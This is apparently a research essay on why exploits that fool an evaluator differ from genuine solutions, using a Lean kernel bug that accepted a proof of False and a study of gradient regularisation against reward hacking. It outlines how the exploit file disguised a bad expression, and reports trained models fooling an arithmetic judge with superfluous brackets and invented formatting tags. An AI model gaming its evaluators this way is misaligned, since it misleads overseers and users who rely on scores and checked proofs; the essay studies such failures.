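# Narrowness under perturbation of the solution versus perturbation of the evaluator

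## Solutions, evaluators and two kinds of fragility

A solution is narrow when its acceptance depends on small details of the solution or the evaluator. A slight edit to the solution may get it rejected, or a slight change to the evaluator may do so even though the solution is the same. The difference matters when a computer searches for solutions that score well, because the search finds both correct solutions and ones that score well only because of a mistake in the evaluator, and the score alone can't distinguish them.

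A solution is anything submitted for judgement, such as a proof, a program, a text, a plan, or a policy (a rule for choosing actions). The evaluator is whatever scores or accepts it. The intended criterion is what the task setter actually wants, which the evaluator may capture badly. A genuine solution meets the intended criterion. An exploit is a solution that the evaluator accepts even though it fails that criterion.

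### A proof and a counterfeit

A formal proof spells out every step in a fixed artificial language, including the steps a textbook proof leaves to the reader, so that a program called a proof checker can verify it mechanically. The best-known current software for writing and checking formal proofs is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began in 2013. Its users have formalised more than 270,000 theorems.

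A proof assistant is a big program, and big programs contain mistakes, so Lean's designers put the trust in one small part, the kernel. Whether a person, an automatic search or a language model came up with the proof, it becomes a single expression in Lean's core language, called a proof term, which the kernel checks from scratch. Subramanian (2026), in *Lecture 14*, notes from an MIT course, describes the design as "a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms". In Lean every expression has a type, a theorem is itself a type, and a proof of the theorem is an expression of that type, so the kernel checks a proof by confirming that the types fit all the way through.

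A file named peano2 is a very simple example of a genuine solution. It is one of the tests on the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs dozens of rival proof checkers on a shared set of files. The file is 4.5 kilobytes and contains a formal proof that 1 + 1 = 2. A checker can check an equation like this by calculation, unfolding the definitions of the numerals and of addition on both sides and comparing what is left. The official Lean kernel correctly accepts the file.

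The exploit is a file that proves False, a statement that should have no proof in Lean. Because anything follows from False, whoever can prove it can also "prove" any other statement. In July 2026 Lean's developers learned that their kernel would accept such a proof, because of a bug that Ramana Kumar had found and Kiran Gopinathan reported. According to the release note for the repaired version, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a malicious metaprogram (a program that assembles Lean code) could make the kernel accept a proof of False.

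In outline, the trick exploits a missing check in Lean's kernel. Lean lets users define new data types, and a definition may have a parameter that it never uses. When the new type occurred nested inside another type, the kernel failed to check what was supplied for the unused parameter. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* preserves a small file built on this bug, and reports that the file uses a hash collision to disguise a nonsensical expression supplied for that parameter. The expression reads a field of one kind of record from a record of an unrelated kind. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from an expression to compare expressions quickly, and here two different expressions share one. The file then uses the bad expression to build a proof of False.

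The *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* reports that Lean's front end (the part that processes what users write) does check the slot, so somebody typing the same thing into Lean in the ordinary way would have got an error message. The postmortem also attributes the fault to the implementation and not to Lean's underlying theory, which makes the example unusually clear. The intended criterion, a set of logical rules, was correct, but the evaluator, a program meant to apply those rules, failed to do so in one situation.

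So the same kernel accepted both a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 and a proof of False, and its output for the two looked alike.

Whether something is an exploit doesn't depend on anyone's motives. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, does distinguish honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones meant to mislead, and it advises more precautions against the latter. But an automatic search with no notion of deceit can happen to find a file that the kernel wrongly accepts, and that file is still an exploit.

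For a user who relies on the blue ticks that Lean displays beside a checked proof, the evaluator is the whole system that produces them, not just the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof of that theorem with these ticks in Lean 4.33.1. The fault was in a low-level function for slicing strings, and the company stresses that the kernel's soundness was not at issue.

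### Evaluators for looser criteria

Mathematics is a favourable case because people can write down the intended criterion exactly. Developers can't specify most of what they want from a language model this precisely, so they use substitute criteria.

One substitute is a reward model. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers train a neural network to give higher scores to the answers the annotators picked, then use the network to score new answers. Another substitute is a test suite, a set of automatic checks that run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A third is a language-model judge, which grades answers, often against written instructions.

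Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat all of these as versions of one problem. They write r\*(x, y) for the true worth of an output y in reply to a prompt x, which nobody observes directly, and r̃(x, y) for the score that the evaluator gives it. The difference is what they call the proxy gap:

Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

An exploit has a high score and low worth, so its Δ is well below zero. They call it "reward hacking" when optimisation moves a model towards outputs that raise r̃ but lower r\*.

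The gap has a different source in each case. A reward model may have learned that annotators liked an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, and will then reward those features. A judge inherits the blind spots of the model behind it. Unit tests and answer checkers reward only the final result, so a lucky guess with an invented justification scores as well as honest reasoning, even though these evaluators look more objective. Wang and colleagues use an example close to the Lean pair, in which a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

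### Soundness and completeness

An evaluator can be wrong in two directions. It is sound if it accepts only solutions that meet the intended criterion, and complete if it accepts every solution that does. (A reward model gives out numbers, so the terms apply to it only once someone has fixed a pass mark.)

The kernel that accepted a proof of False was unsound. The lean4lean kernel, a version of the Lean kernel written mostly in Lean, is incomplete: in the arena's current round it rejects all 97 invalid files, but also 7 of the 150 valid ones. A mathematician who relied on lean4lean alone would have discarded that valid work, including a 1.5-gigabyte file named navier-stokes-euler, which the official kernel accepts after about eleven minutes of processor time.

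A checker that gets full marks on the invalid files avoids the mistakes in that collection, but it may still be unsound. The collection has grown from 42 invalid files in an earlier edition to 97 in the current one. It includes the file that proves False because someone had already found the bug.

Soundness and completeness are also each very easy to achieve without the other. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "always-reject"* documents a dummy program that rejects everything. It scored 42 out of 42 on soundness and 0 out of 94 on completeness, rejecting even the proof that 1 + 1 = 2. A program that accepted everything would be perfectly complete but equally useless.

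### Why robustness cuts both ways

An optimiser is any procedure that generates solutions and uses their scores to find higher-scoring ones. Reinforcement learning is an optimiser because it adjusts a model to produce more of what scored well. So is a script that runs thousands of programs against a test suite and keeps the best.

Some optimisers look for robust solutions by rating each solution x on the average of the score s over x and solutions close to it, rather than on s(x) alone. They therefore avoid narrow peaks. Suppose one solution scores 1 while its 99 nearest neighbours all score 0, and a second solution and its 99 nearest neighbours all score 0.6. An ordinary optimiser picks the first, but an averaging optimiser picks the second, because it rates the first at 0.01 and the second at 0.6.

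This is attractive if exploits are at narrow peaks, and the proof of False does look like one. It works only if a malformed expression is in exactly the slot that the kernel skipped and the fingerprints match. Most edits to the disguised expression should spoil the match, so that the disguise no longer works. Averaging over the neighbouring files leaves the proof with almost none of its score.

The proof that 1 + 1 = 2 is just as fragile. Replacing the last numeral with a 3 makes the statement false, and changing another symbol in the proof term usually causes a type error. The average score over neighbouring files is again close to zero, but this time the optimiser has discarded a correct answer. If all the correct answers to a problem are this fragile, an optimiser that avoids narrow peaks avoids all of them. It goes instead to a broad plateau, if the score has one, for answers that are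 roughly right or just well presented.

Averaging scores over nearby solutions therefore helps if the narrow peaks are exploits, and does harm if they are the only right answers. We cannot tell which is the case from the scores of a solution and its neighbours alone.

### The hypothesis

The proposed remedy is to keep the solution fixed and change the evaluator, by running the same two files through other checkers that are supposed to apply the same rules. Those checkers should also accept the proof that 1 + 1 = 2, because it was accepted under the rules. The proof of False was accepted only because one program lacks a check, so a program that has the check should reject it.

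Lean is a convenient place to try this because several people have written kernels for it in different programming languages. The Lean developers encourage this, reasoning that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that checking with only one would miss. In the arena's current round, 35 of the 36 checkers accept peano2. Of those 36, one accepts the file that proves False, 31 reject it, and four reach no verdict.

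That contrast makes the hypothesis look better supported than it is. It concerns a single pair of files, and the arena took its invalid file from a bug report that was already public, so the developers of the other checkers have had a chance to fix their own programs. The July 2026 release note provides better evidence, because it reports that nanoda, an external checker Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, did not have the bug when the official kernel did.

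The general hypothesis is that exploits are evaluator-narrow and genuine solutions are not, though genuine solutions may be solution-narrow. An answer is solution-narrow if the evaluator would reject it after most small changes to the answer. An answer is evaluator-narrow if the current evaluator accepts it but most others in an evaluator family would not. An evaluator family is a set of alternative evaluators with a probability for each. Both terms are imprecise until someone specifies which changes count as small and which evaluators belong to the family. Only evaluator-narrowness distinguishes the genuine proof from the proof of False, because the proof of False is narrow in both senses. The slogan is that the proof breaks when one alters the proof and the exploit breaks when one alters the checker. This is true of the pair, but the first half does not distinguish them because altering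 the exploit usually breaks it too.

Two kinds of finding would count against the hypothesis. One is an exploit that most of the family accepts. This could easily happen if the evaluators share a flaw, as even separate programs sometimes do. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean derives directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. Lean's developers also caution in the July release note that a single file can combine the bug in their kernel with an unrelated bug in another checker.

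The other is a genuine solution that most of the family rejects, which would require widespread incompleteness. The seven valid files that lean4lean rejects are only a mild case, because many other checkers accept them. More serious cases would be a correct proof that was too demanding for nearly every available checker, or a correct answer that only an unusually competent judge could recognise as correct.

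One clear case of either kind is enough to refute the hypothesis as a definition of an exploit. As a practical test that averages over evaluators instead of solutions, it could still be useful despite some exceptions. Its usefulness would depend on how often they occur and on whether optimising against the whole family of evaluators would produce more of them.

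## Narrowness under changes to the solution

To measure solution-narrowness, one has to put a number on how often a solution survives a small change. Let V be an evaluator that returns 1 for accept and 0 for reject, and let x be a solution that it accepts. Let D be a distribution of changes, meaning a list of the small changes somebody might make to x, with a probability for each. The survival of x is the probability that V still accepts after a random change:

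σ(x) = Pr[V(x′) = 1], where x′ is x after a random change from D

A solution x is solution-narrow, relative to V and D, if V accepts it and its survival σ(x) is below one half. It is broad if σ(x) is close to 1. Survival also counts any wrong acceptances by V, so an evaluator that accepts everything gives every solution a survival of 1.

Some solutions are lists of numbers, such as the parameters of a neural network, and some evaluators give scores. Researchers then often use the worst case, which is the largest drop in score s within a radius r:

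drop(x, r) = max [s(x) − s(x′)], over all x′ within distance r of x

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses a version of this for a network's training loss L, which is lower for better networks. This version, called ε-sharpness, is the largest rise in loss within radius ε, divided by 1 + L.

The average and the worst case can differ greatly. If one of 1,960 neighbours fails, survival is above 99.9% but the largest drop is total. Almost every accepted proof has some neighbour that fails, so the worst case does little to distinguish one proof from another, and survival is the better measure for proofs.

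### A worked count

Suppose a proof is 40 symbols long and uses an alphabet of 50 symbols. Each of the 40 places could hold any of 49 other symbols, so there are 40 × 49 = 1,960 ways to change exactly one symbol. Suppose the checker still accepts 60 of the resulting proofs. If D gives every change the same probability, survival is 60/1,960, or about 3%, and the proof is solution-narrow.

The figure depends on D. If D also allows deleting or inserting a symbol, it gains 40 deletions and 2,050 insertions (50 symbols at each of 41 places). Some of these may be harmless, such as an extra space that the checker ignores.

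Real proofs are easy to break too, though how easy is unclear. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) damaged 39,492 Lean proofs that compiled, to create training data for models that repair proofs. They replaced one cited theorem with a related one, or swapped up to three tactics (commands that have Lean fill in a step automatically) for similar tactics. They also had a language model rewrite a single line, or up to half of the proof. They collected 260,125 failing variants, between six and seven per proof. But they discarded every variant that still compiled, so the collection shows that there are many ways to break a proof but not how often a changed proof still compiles.

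Their unsuccessful attempts suggest that the rate would depend heavily on D. When they asked a language model to plant a well-known type of Lean mistake in a proof, the result often still compiled. Proofs also often compiled after a model translated them into Lean 3, an older version of the language, and back. A language model tends to turn one plausible proof into another, so its changes are probably much less likely to break a proof than random symbol swaps.

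In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) randomly deleted, copied or swapped pieces of code in 22 programs and counted how often the result still passed the program's test suite. This measures survival under another name, with the test suite as evaluator. The average was 36.8%, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%. These rates are surprisingly high given software's reputation for being brittle.

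Weak tests may explain part of that survival, since a change that breaks an untested feature still passes. Software testers have long treated surviving changes as a sign that a test suite misses things. Schulte and colleagues argue that weak tests are not the whole explanation, because survival had only a limited relation to how much of the code the tests covered, and many of the surviving programs still did what their designers intended. Even so, a survival rate always depends on both how much the solution can change and still work and how lenient the evaluator is.

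### The same proof in another encoding

Writing each symbol of the 40-symbol proof three times in a row gives a 120-symbol string. The checker decodes this string by taking the majority symbol in each block of three, then checks the 40-symbol result as before. There are 120 × 49 = 5,880 ways to change one symbol, and in every case the other two symbols in the block still form a majority, so the checker recovers the original proof. The share of one-symbol changes that leave the proof valid therefore rises from about 3% to 100%, though the mathematics is the same.

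Two simultaneous changes do little more damage. They can defeat the vote only if they fall in the same block, as 120 of the 7,140 pairs of places do, so the survival rate is still at least 98.3%.

Adding a checksum can just as easily lower survival to 0%. Each symbol gets a number from 0 to 49, and each string gets a 41st symbol equal to the remainder when the sum of the other 40 is divided by 50. The checker rejects any string whose last symbol doesn't match this remainder. Changing any one symbol causes a mismatch, so the checker rejects every string with a one-symbol change.

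In both cases the evaluator has changed along with the solution. The original checker would have rejected the tripled string as gibberish, and accepts it only because a decoder now runs first. Equivalently, the checker is the same but D is different, because the choice of encoding determines which changes count as small. Changing one symbol of the tripled proof and then decoding it leaves the 40-symbol proof unchanged.

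Tripling also doesn't distinguish proofs from exploits. If the original checker wrongly accepts some 40-symbol string, the tripled version of that string also passes after any one-symbol change.

### Proofs that tolerate corruption

Computer scientists have a much more refined kind of redundancy, the probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP. Somebody rewrites an ordinary proof as a longer string. The verifier tosses coins, reads a few symbols at places that depend on the coins, and accepts or rejects on the basis of those symbols alone. In the standard definition, which Bhangale, Harsha and colleagues (2020) set out in *Rigid Matrices From Rectangular PCPs*, a PCP system has its own, probabilistic versions of completeness and soundness:

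- Completeness: if the claim is true, there is a string that the verifier accepts with probability 1.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier accepts every string with probability less than s, where s is a chosen error bound.

The PCP theorem covers all claims in NP, roughly those with proofs that a computer can check quickly. It states that anyone with an ordinary proof of such a claim can rewrite the proof so that a constant number of queries is enough, however long the proof is. The rewritten proof is longer, but only by a polynomial factor.

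Spot checks don't work on an ordinary proof, because one false line among ten thousand can ruin it, and a verifier that reads three random lines will almost certainly miss it. Fixing the three lines in advance wouldn't help either. The tutorial notes *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) explain that the proof would then effectively have constant size. The PCP encoding makes the symbols depend on one another so strongly that, if the claim is false, a noticeable share of the possible checks must fail whatever the string contains.

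Bhangale and colleagues illustrate one of the building blocks with a simple test due to Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld. Let f be a function that assigns a bit to every string of m bits, and let the "proof" be a complete table of its values. The verifier tests whether f is linear, meaning that f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. It picks x and y at random, reads the table at x, y and x + y, and accepts if the three values add up to 0. A linear function always passes. The table is redundant, because m bits are enough to specify a linear function and the table has 2^m entries. With m = 10, the table has 1,024 entries for 10 bits of information.

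Suppose somebody corrupts 1% of a correct table. Each of the three places the verifier reads is equally likely to be anywhere in the table, so each has a 1% chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least one is corrupt is at most 3%. If none is corrupt, the verifier reads what it would have read in the correct table, and accepts.

The same reasoning applies to any PCP whose verifier is smooth, meaning it is equally likely to query any position in the proof. If a string differs from a correct proof in a fraction δ of its positions, a smooth verifier that makes q queries accepts it with probability at least 1 − qδ. When a single symbol in a long proof is wrong, this bound is very close to 1.

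If every check read the first symbol of the proof, changing that symbol could make all of them fail. Standard PCPs are not always smooth, but according to Bhangale and colleagues they can be made smooth with little overhead. *Probabilistically Checkable Reconfiguration Proofs and Inapproximability of Reconfiguration Problems* (2024) cites a similar theorem that smooth verifiers with a constant number of queries exist for a stronger type of PCP, in which the verifier samples part of the claim itself instead of reading all of it.

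### Rescaling a neural network

Tripled proofs and PCPs both need a new evaluator. Narrowness can also change when the evaluator stays the same, as Dinh and colleagues showed for neural networks. They were responding to a popular explanation that trained networks do well on unseen data because training finds flat minima, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss.

Suppose a network has one input x and two parameters, and its output is θ₂ · max(0, θ₁x). Multiplying θ₁ by 10 and dividing θ₂ by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every x, so the parameter settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function. If the only training example is the input 1 with target 1, and the loss is half the squared error, both settings have zero loss. Adding 0.1 to θ₂ in each changes the first network's output on that example to 1.1 and the second's to 2. The first network's loss is then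 0.005, and the second's is 0.5, a hundred times as much.

Dinh and colleagues prove the general result for networks built from such units (rectifiers, which replace negative values with zero). At any minimum where the loss has some curvature, rescaling the layers can make the curvature arbitrarily large without changing the function the network computes. Rescaling can also make ε-sharpness high, by shrinking the first layer until it lies within ε of zero and enlarging the second to compensate. The ball of radius ε around the rescaled network then contains a network whose first layer is exactly zero, which gives the same output for every input.

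A third measure, the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant, fails because it is infinite for every minimum, so by this measure all minima are equally flat. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem with layer rescaling for a version of ε-sharpness that searches only a random subspace. They conclude that flatness "can not be divorced from the particular parametrization of the model or input space".

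Comments are a close analogue for proofs. If a 360-symbol comment is added to the 40-symbol proof and the checker ignores the comment's contents, the file has 400 × 49 = 19,600 one-symbol variants. All 17,640 changes inside the comment are harmless, as are 60 of the others, so survival is 17,700/19,600, or about 90%. The checker and the proof are unchanged, and a long comment can be added to an exploit in the same way.

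The obvious fix is to measure distance by how much a change affects the solution's behavior rather than by how many parameters or symbols it alters. This is possible to some extent for networks. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) defines sharpness using a metric based on the network's output probabilities. It proves that parameter changes that preserve the network's function do not change this sharpness, although they can make ordinary sharpness arbitrarily large or small.

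Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, instead treats all parameter settings related by a symmetry, such as rescaling, as a single point, and measures curvature on the resulting reduced space. For a network that fits its training data exactly under squared-error loss, this curvature equals the average squared sensitivity of the network's outputs to changes in the reduced parameters. Under further assumptions about the first layer, it also limits how strongly the outputs react to small changes in the inputs. Some arbitrariness remains, because Miyagawa still has to choose a metric on the reduced space.

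A good solution may also be sharp. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) reports large experiments in which sharper minima often appeared when standard methods for reducing overfitting were used, and these minima could coincide with better performance on new data. The paper treats sharpness as depending on the function that the network learns. Sharpness alone is therefore not enough to show that an optimum is an exploit.

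### Form and content

For proofs, the counterpart of rescaling is a change of form, which leaves the argument unchanged. Renaming a bound variable is a change of form, as when "for every n, n + 0 = n" becomes "for every m, m + 0 = m". So is swapping the order of two lemmas when neither depends on the other. A change of content alters the statement being proved or the argument for it.

Counting changed symbols does not distinguish changes in notation from changes in the argument. Renaming a variable that occurs three times takes three simultaneous changes but leaves the argument the same, while replacing a plus sign with a multiplication sign takes one change and usually invalidates the proof. If a checker rejected a proof because of a new variable name, the renaming would be a better test of the evaluator than of the proof.

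It therefore makes sense to leave changes of form out of D. Suppose that 45 of the 60 survivors in the worked count only rename a variable that the proof introduces and never uses. Excluding them leaves 15 survivors among 1,915 changes of content, or about 0.8%, so the fairer distance makes valid proofs look narrower in this example.

A solution can still work after its content changes, and software has plenty of examples. Schulte and colleagues describe a sorting program that sorts the left part of a list and then the right part. Swapping the two steps changes the order of execution but not the output. They also give two programs that both find the smallest of three numbers, one by comparing them and the other by sorting the whole array. On an array of four numbers, which the specification doesn't cover, the two can give different answers.

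Some surviving variants differ enough from the original program to improve on it. Schulte and colleagues planted bugs in 11 programs, withheld a test that exposed each bug, and generated populations of 5,000 variants that still passed the remaining tests. In eight of the programs, at least one variant also passed the withheld test.

For proofs, even the line between form and content is unclear. *Accepted proofs* (2023) raises the question of whether proofs fall into equivalence classes, each containing the same proof in different forms. Two proofs that use the same idea but different lemmas could count as one proof or two, depending on how fine the classes are.

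### Is there a distance that makes valid proofs broad?

A trivial distance function puts all valid proofs of a theorem at distance zero from one another and everything else far away. Every valid proof is then perfectly broad. But computing this distance requires already knowing which proofs are valid, and anyone who knows that does not need a test for exploits.

Distances that ignore the rules of logic have the opposite defect. Tripling and long comments make valid proofs broad, but they do the same for every other file that the checker accepts. A distance that treats all numerals alike will always put "1 + 1 = 2" right next to "1 + 1 = 3". This does not rule out a useful distance, and one might work for some restricted family of problems. But it would have to favour valid proofs over invalid ones, and it is hard to see how it could do so without using the rules that separate them.

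Human readers treat valid proofs as broad. A referee who finds a wrong sign in line 12 usually corrects it and reads on. Avigad (2019), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, contrasts the "inherent fragility" of formal derivations with the ways mathematicians manage to be reliable in practice. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) notes that published proofs often contain errors, and cites his argument that standard mathematical methods work partly because they are robust against small errors. *Accepted proofs* describes it as interesting that people who formalise proofs consider formal proofs more trustworthy when they are so much more fragile.

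The referee does much the same job as the decoder in the tripling example, but without two spare copies of the symbol to consult. Instead, the referee uses an understanding of which steps would be valid to work out what the author must have meant.

PCPs come closest to a positive answer. The encoding requires only the rules in a form that a computer can run, not a list of valid proofs. It makes correct proofs broad, and no string for a false claim reaches an acceptance probability of s. However, the rules are those of whichever checker somebody encodes. For example, for the Lean kernel with the bug of July 2026, the claim "This kernel accepts some file of at most a given size, within a given running time, as a proof of False" is true, and the malicious file is a valid proof of that claim. Encoded as a PCP, the exploit tolerates corruption as well as the proof that 1 + 1 = 2 does.

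## The argument that sharp optima are exploits

Changing the encoding can make almost any solution narrow or broad, but people who train a language model usually stick to one encoding, and within it narrowness might still be a useful warning sign. The best-developed argument for this is in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an ICML paper by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026). The paper argues that a model that exploits a faulty reward has often reached a sharp peak of that reward, so training that favours flatter regions should produce fewer exploits.

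Ackermann and colleagues study reinforcement learning where the policy is a language model with parameters φ. They call the evaluator's score r̃ the proxy reward and an answer's true worth r\* the true reward. Training adjusts φ to raise the expected score J(φ), the average of r̃ over the policy's answers. As the policy changes, it starts to produce answers unlike those used to develop the proxy, and the proxy may become less accurate on them.

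The usual precaution is a KL penalty, which subtracts from the objective a measure of how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from the initial model's. This prevents some exploits but also limits what the model can learn. Ackermann and colleagues instead maximise

J(φ) − γ‖∇J(φ)‖²

Here ∇J(φ) is the gradient, which lists how fast the expected score changes as each parameter changes, ‖∇J(φ)‖ is its size, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. They call this gradient regularisation. They would prefer to penalise the proxy's error directly, but measuring that error would take new comparisons of answers every time the policy changed. The size of the gradient takes little compute to estimate, and they use three premises to connect it to the error.

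### A small gradient leads to a flat maximum

When the parameters move a short distance, the expected score changes by at most that distance times the steepest slope along the way. The score is therefore nearly constant around any setting where the slopes are gentle. The gradient is zero at the exact top of a smooth peak, however sharp, so the penalty has to act during the climb, by making steep approaches less attractive.

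This premise is well supported, but it isn't guaranteed to hold. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, is a closely related method that trains a network against small worst-case changes to its parameters. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that even in convex problems, the simplest kind of optimisation problem, SAM can settle at a minimum that isn't flat. An idealised version does reach a flat minimum, but that minimum sometimes does worse on new data than the solution ordinary gradient descent finds. Using SAM and other methods, Mason-Williams and colleagues also often got better results alongside sharper minima. Better results from a flatness-seeking method therefore don't by themselves show that flatness caused them.

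### A flat maximum leaves few sharp pairs

The next premise is about answers rather than parameters. Two answers form a sharp pair if they are within distance δ of each other but their scores differ by more than K. P(S) is the probability that two answers drawn independently from the policy for the same prompt form a sharp pair. Ackermann and colleagues prove that P(S) is small at a flat maximum.

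The proof treats an answer as a point in continuous space, equal to a mean answer plus random Gaussian noise Z. It also assumes that the slope of the proxy reward changes at a rate of at most β. Suppose that shifting the mean answer by up to D lowers the expected score by at most h. The slope of the proxy at the mean answer is then at most

G = h/D + βD/2 + β·E‖Z‖

where E‖Z‖ is the average size of the noise. No sharp pair can occur within a distance r = (K/δ − G)/β of the mean answer, because the proxy isn't steep enough there. At least one answer in any sharp pair must therefore lie further out, which gives P(S) ≤ 2·Pr(‖Z‖ > r).

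For example, suppose answers are single numbers, β = 1, D = 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. A pair of answers is sharp if they are within 0.4 of each other and their scores differ by more than 2. If h is 1.5, at most about 1.4% of pairs are sharp, but if h is 2, the bound rises to about 97% and is almost useless.

The result does not strictly apply to language models, because they produce strings of discrete symbols instead of points in a continuous space. How far the mean answer moves when the parameters shift also depends on how the network is parametrised, so the encoding problem arises here too.

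### A sharp pair shows that the proxy is wrong

For their last premise, Ackermann and colleagues assume that the true reward is Lipschitz, meaning that the true rewards of two answers never differ by more than a fixed constant L times the distance between them. Nearby answers therefore have similar true rewards, so if the proxy gives them very different scores, at least one of those scores must be wrong.

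Proposition 3.4 in their paper puts a number on the error. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their true rewards. The proposition is

excess loss ≥ 2 · (g(K) − g(Lδ))² · P(S), provided that K > Lδ

- The Bradley–Terry loss measures how badly a reward predicts annotators' choices between pairs of the policy's answers. The excess loss is the proxy's loss minus the loss of the true reward.
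- g(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred.
- Lδ is the largest difference in true reward between two answers within distance δ.
- K is the gap in proxy reward that makes a close pair sharp, and P(S) is how often the policy produces such a pair.

Let K = 2, δ = 0.4 and L = 0.25, so that Lδ = 0.1. Annotators comparing a sharp pair would split at most 52.5% to 47.5%, because g(0.1) is about 0.525. The proxy predicts a split of at least 88% to 12%, because g(2) is about 0.881. The excess loss on each sharp pair is at least twice the square of the difference between the true and predicted probabilities, or about 0.25. If a tenth of all pairs are sharp, the excess loss is at least 0.025 overall. For comparison, predicting 50% for every pair gives a total loss of about 0.69.

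Because this is a lower bound, many sharp pairs imply an inaccurate proxy, but a proxy with none can still be inaccurate. For example, a proxy that gave every answer the same high score would have no sharp pairs, but it couldn't distinguish good answers from bad ones. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they do not show whether their penalty prevents training from settling in flat regions where the proxy is wrong.

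When two similar answers get very different proxy scores, the gap also doesn't show which score is wrong. The higher-scoring answer may be an exploit, or it may be a genuine solution and the proxy may have scored its equally good neighbour too low.

### Tracking sharpness in summarisation

Ackermann and colleagues tested the connection by training models to summarise Reddit posts. They used a reward model with 8 billion parameters in place of human preferences to have a consistent standard of truth. They then trained a smaller reward model on the larger one's outputs to serve as the proxy.

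In the run they examined most closely, Ackermann and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters using reference resets, a variant of the KL penalty. At regular intervals, every 200 steps in most of these experiments, the current policy replaced the model from which the penalty measures distance. They expected this to favour flat regions indirectly, because ordinary gradient descent already tends to reduce the gradient late in training. They estimated sharpness by making 32 random changes to the parameters and recording the largest fall in expected score. They also had the policy write new summaries and measured how badly the proxy predicted the large reward model's preferences among them.

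After each reset, the gradient norm jumped while the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, sharpness and the proxy's loss all fell. In a separate experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, strong gradient regularisation brought the proxy's loss below its starting value, which neither a KL penalty nor reference resets did. The policy had moved to answers on which the proxy was more accurate than on the proxy's own training answers.

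Reference resets also raised the share of summaries that the large reward model preferred to a reference summary. This win rate rose from 62.2% with an ordinary KL penalty to 78.1% with resets for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and from 68.5% to 76.4% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did not benefit (82.5% with the ordinary penalty, 82.0% with resets). Weakening the KL penalty alone did not work as well as the resets.

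These runs are direct evidence that flatness and proxy accuracy can change together. They don't show that sharpness caused the errors, since several quantities change together as a run stabilises. To save computing time, the method estimates its penalty from answers it has already sampled, although the calculation strictly calls for new answers from the slightly altered policy. In a comparison on the summarisation task, new answers gave a win rate of 53.0% at best, while reused answers reached 58.4%. This result fits the theory poorly, because the version closer to the theory did worse, but a single run per setting is thin evidence.

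### Instructions and arithmetic

Two further sets of experiments compared gradient regularisation with other training methods. Results on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions for a language model, are win rates against reference answers. Results on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, are the percentage of test problems solved correctly. All the models are from the Qwen 2.5 family, with sizes in billions of parameters.

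| Training | AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, 3B | GSM8K with judge, 0.5B | GSM8K with judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Gradient regularisation did best in every column. The AlpacaFarm figures are weaker evidence about exploits because GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences used to train the reward model and judged the final answers. If GPT-4.1 Nano wrongly preferred some style of answer, that style could have raised both the reward in training and the win rate in testing.

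The arithmetic experiment is more revealing because an independent check of the final answer shows whether the judge was right. During training, the judge, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, received the problem, the correct solution and the policy's answer with its reasoning, and scored the answer's correctness from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the share of test problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Ackermann and colleagues saw models in this setting fool the judge by adding superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags. In a run with the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the gradient norm rose as the exploitation began.

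The effect is large, but the experiments used small models. The largest policy has 3 billion parameters, and the judge that failed so badly has 1.5 billion. The GSM8K results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy average three runs, while those for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy have no measure of spread. Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune the strength of either penalty for GSM8K, so tuning could change the gap between the two methods. Stronger judges should be harder to exploit. In a further test with the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, gradient regularisation with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge did about as well as unpenalised training with a 4-billion-parameter judge.

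### Proofs and exact answers

The Lipschitz premise is plausible for summaries, because replacing one adjective in a good summary usually leaves it good. But in a formal proof, changing one symbol can reduce the true reward from 1 to 0.

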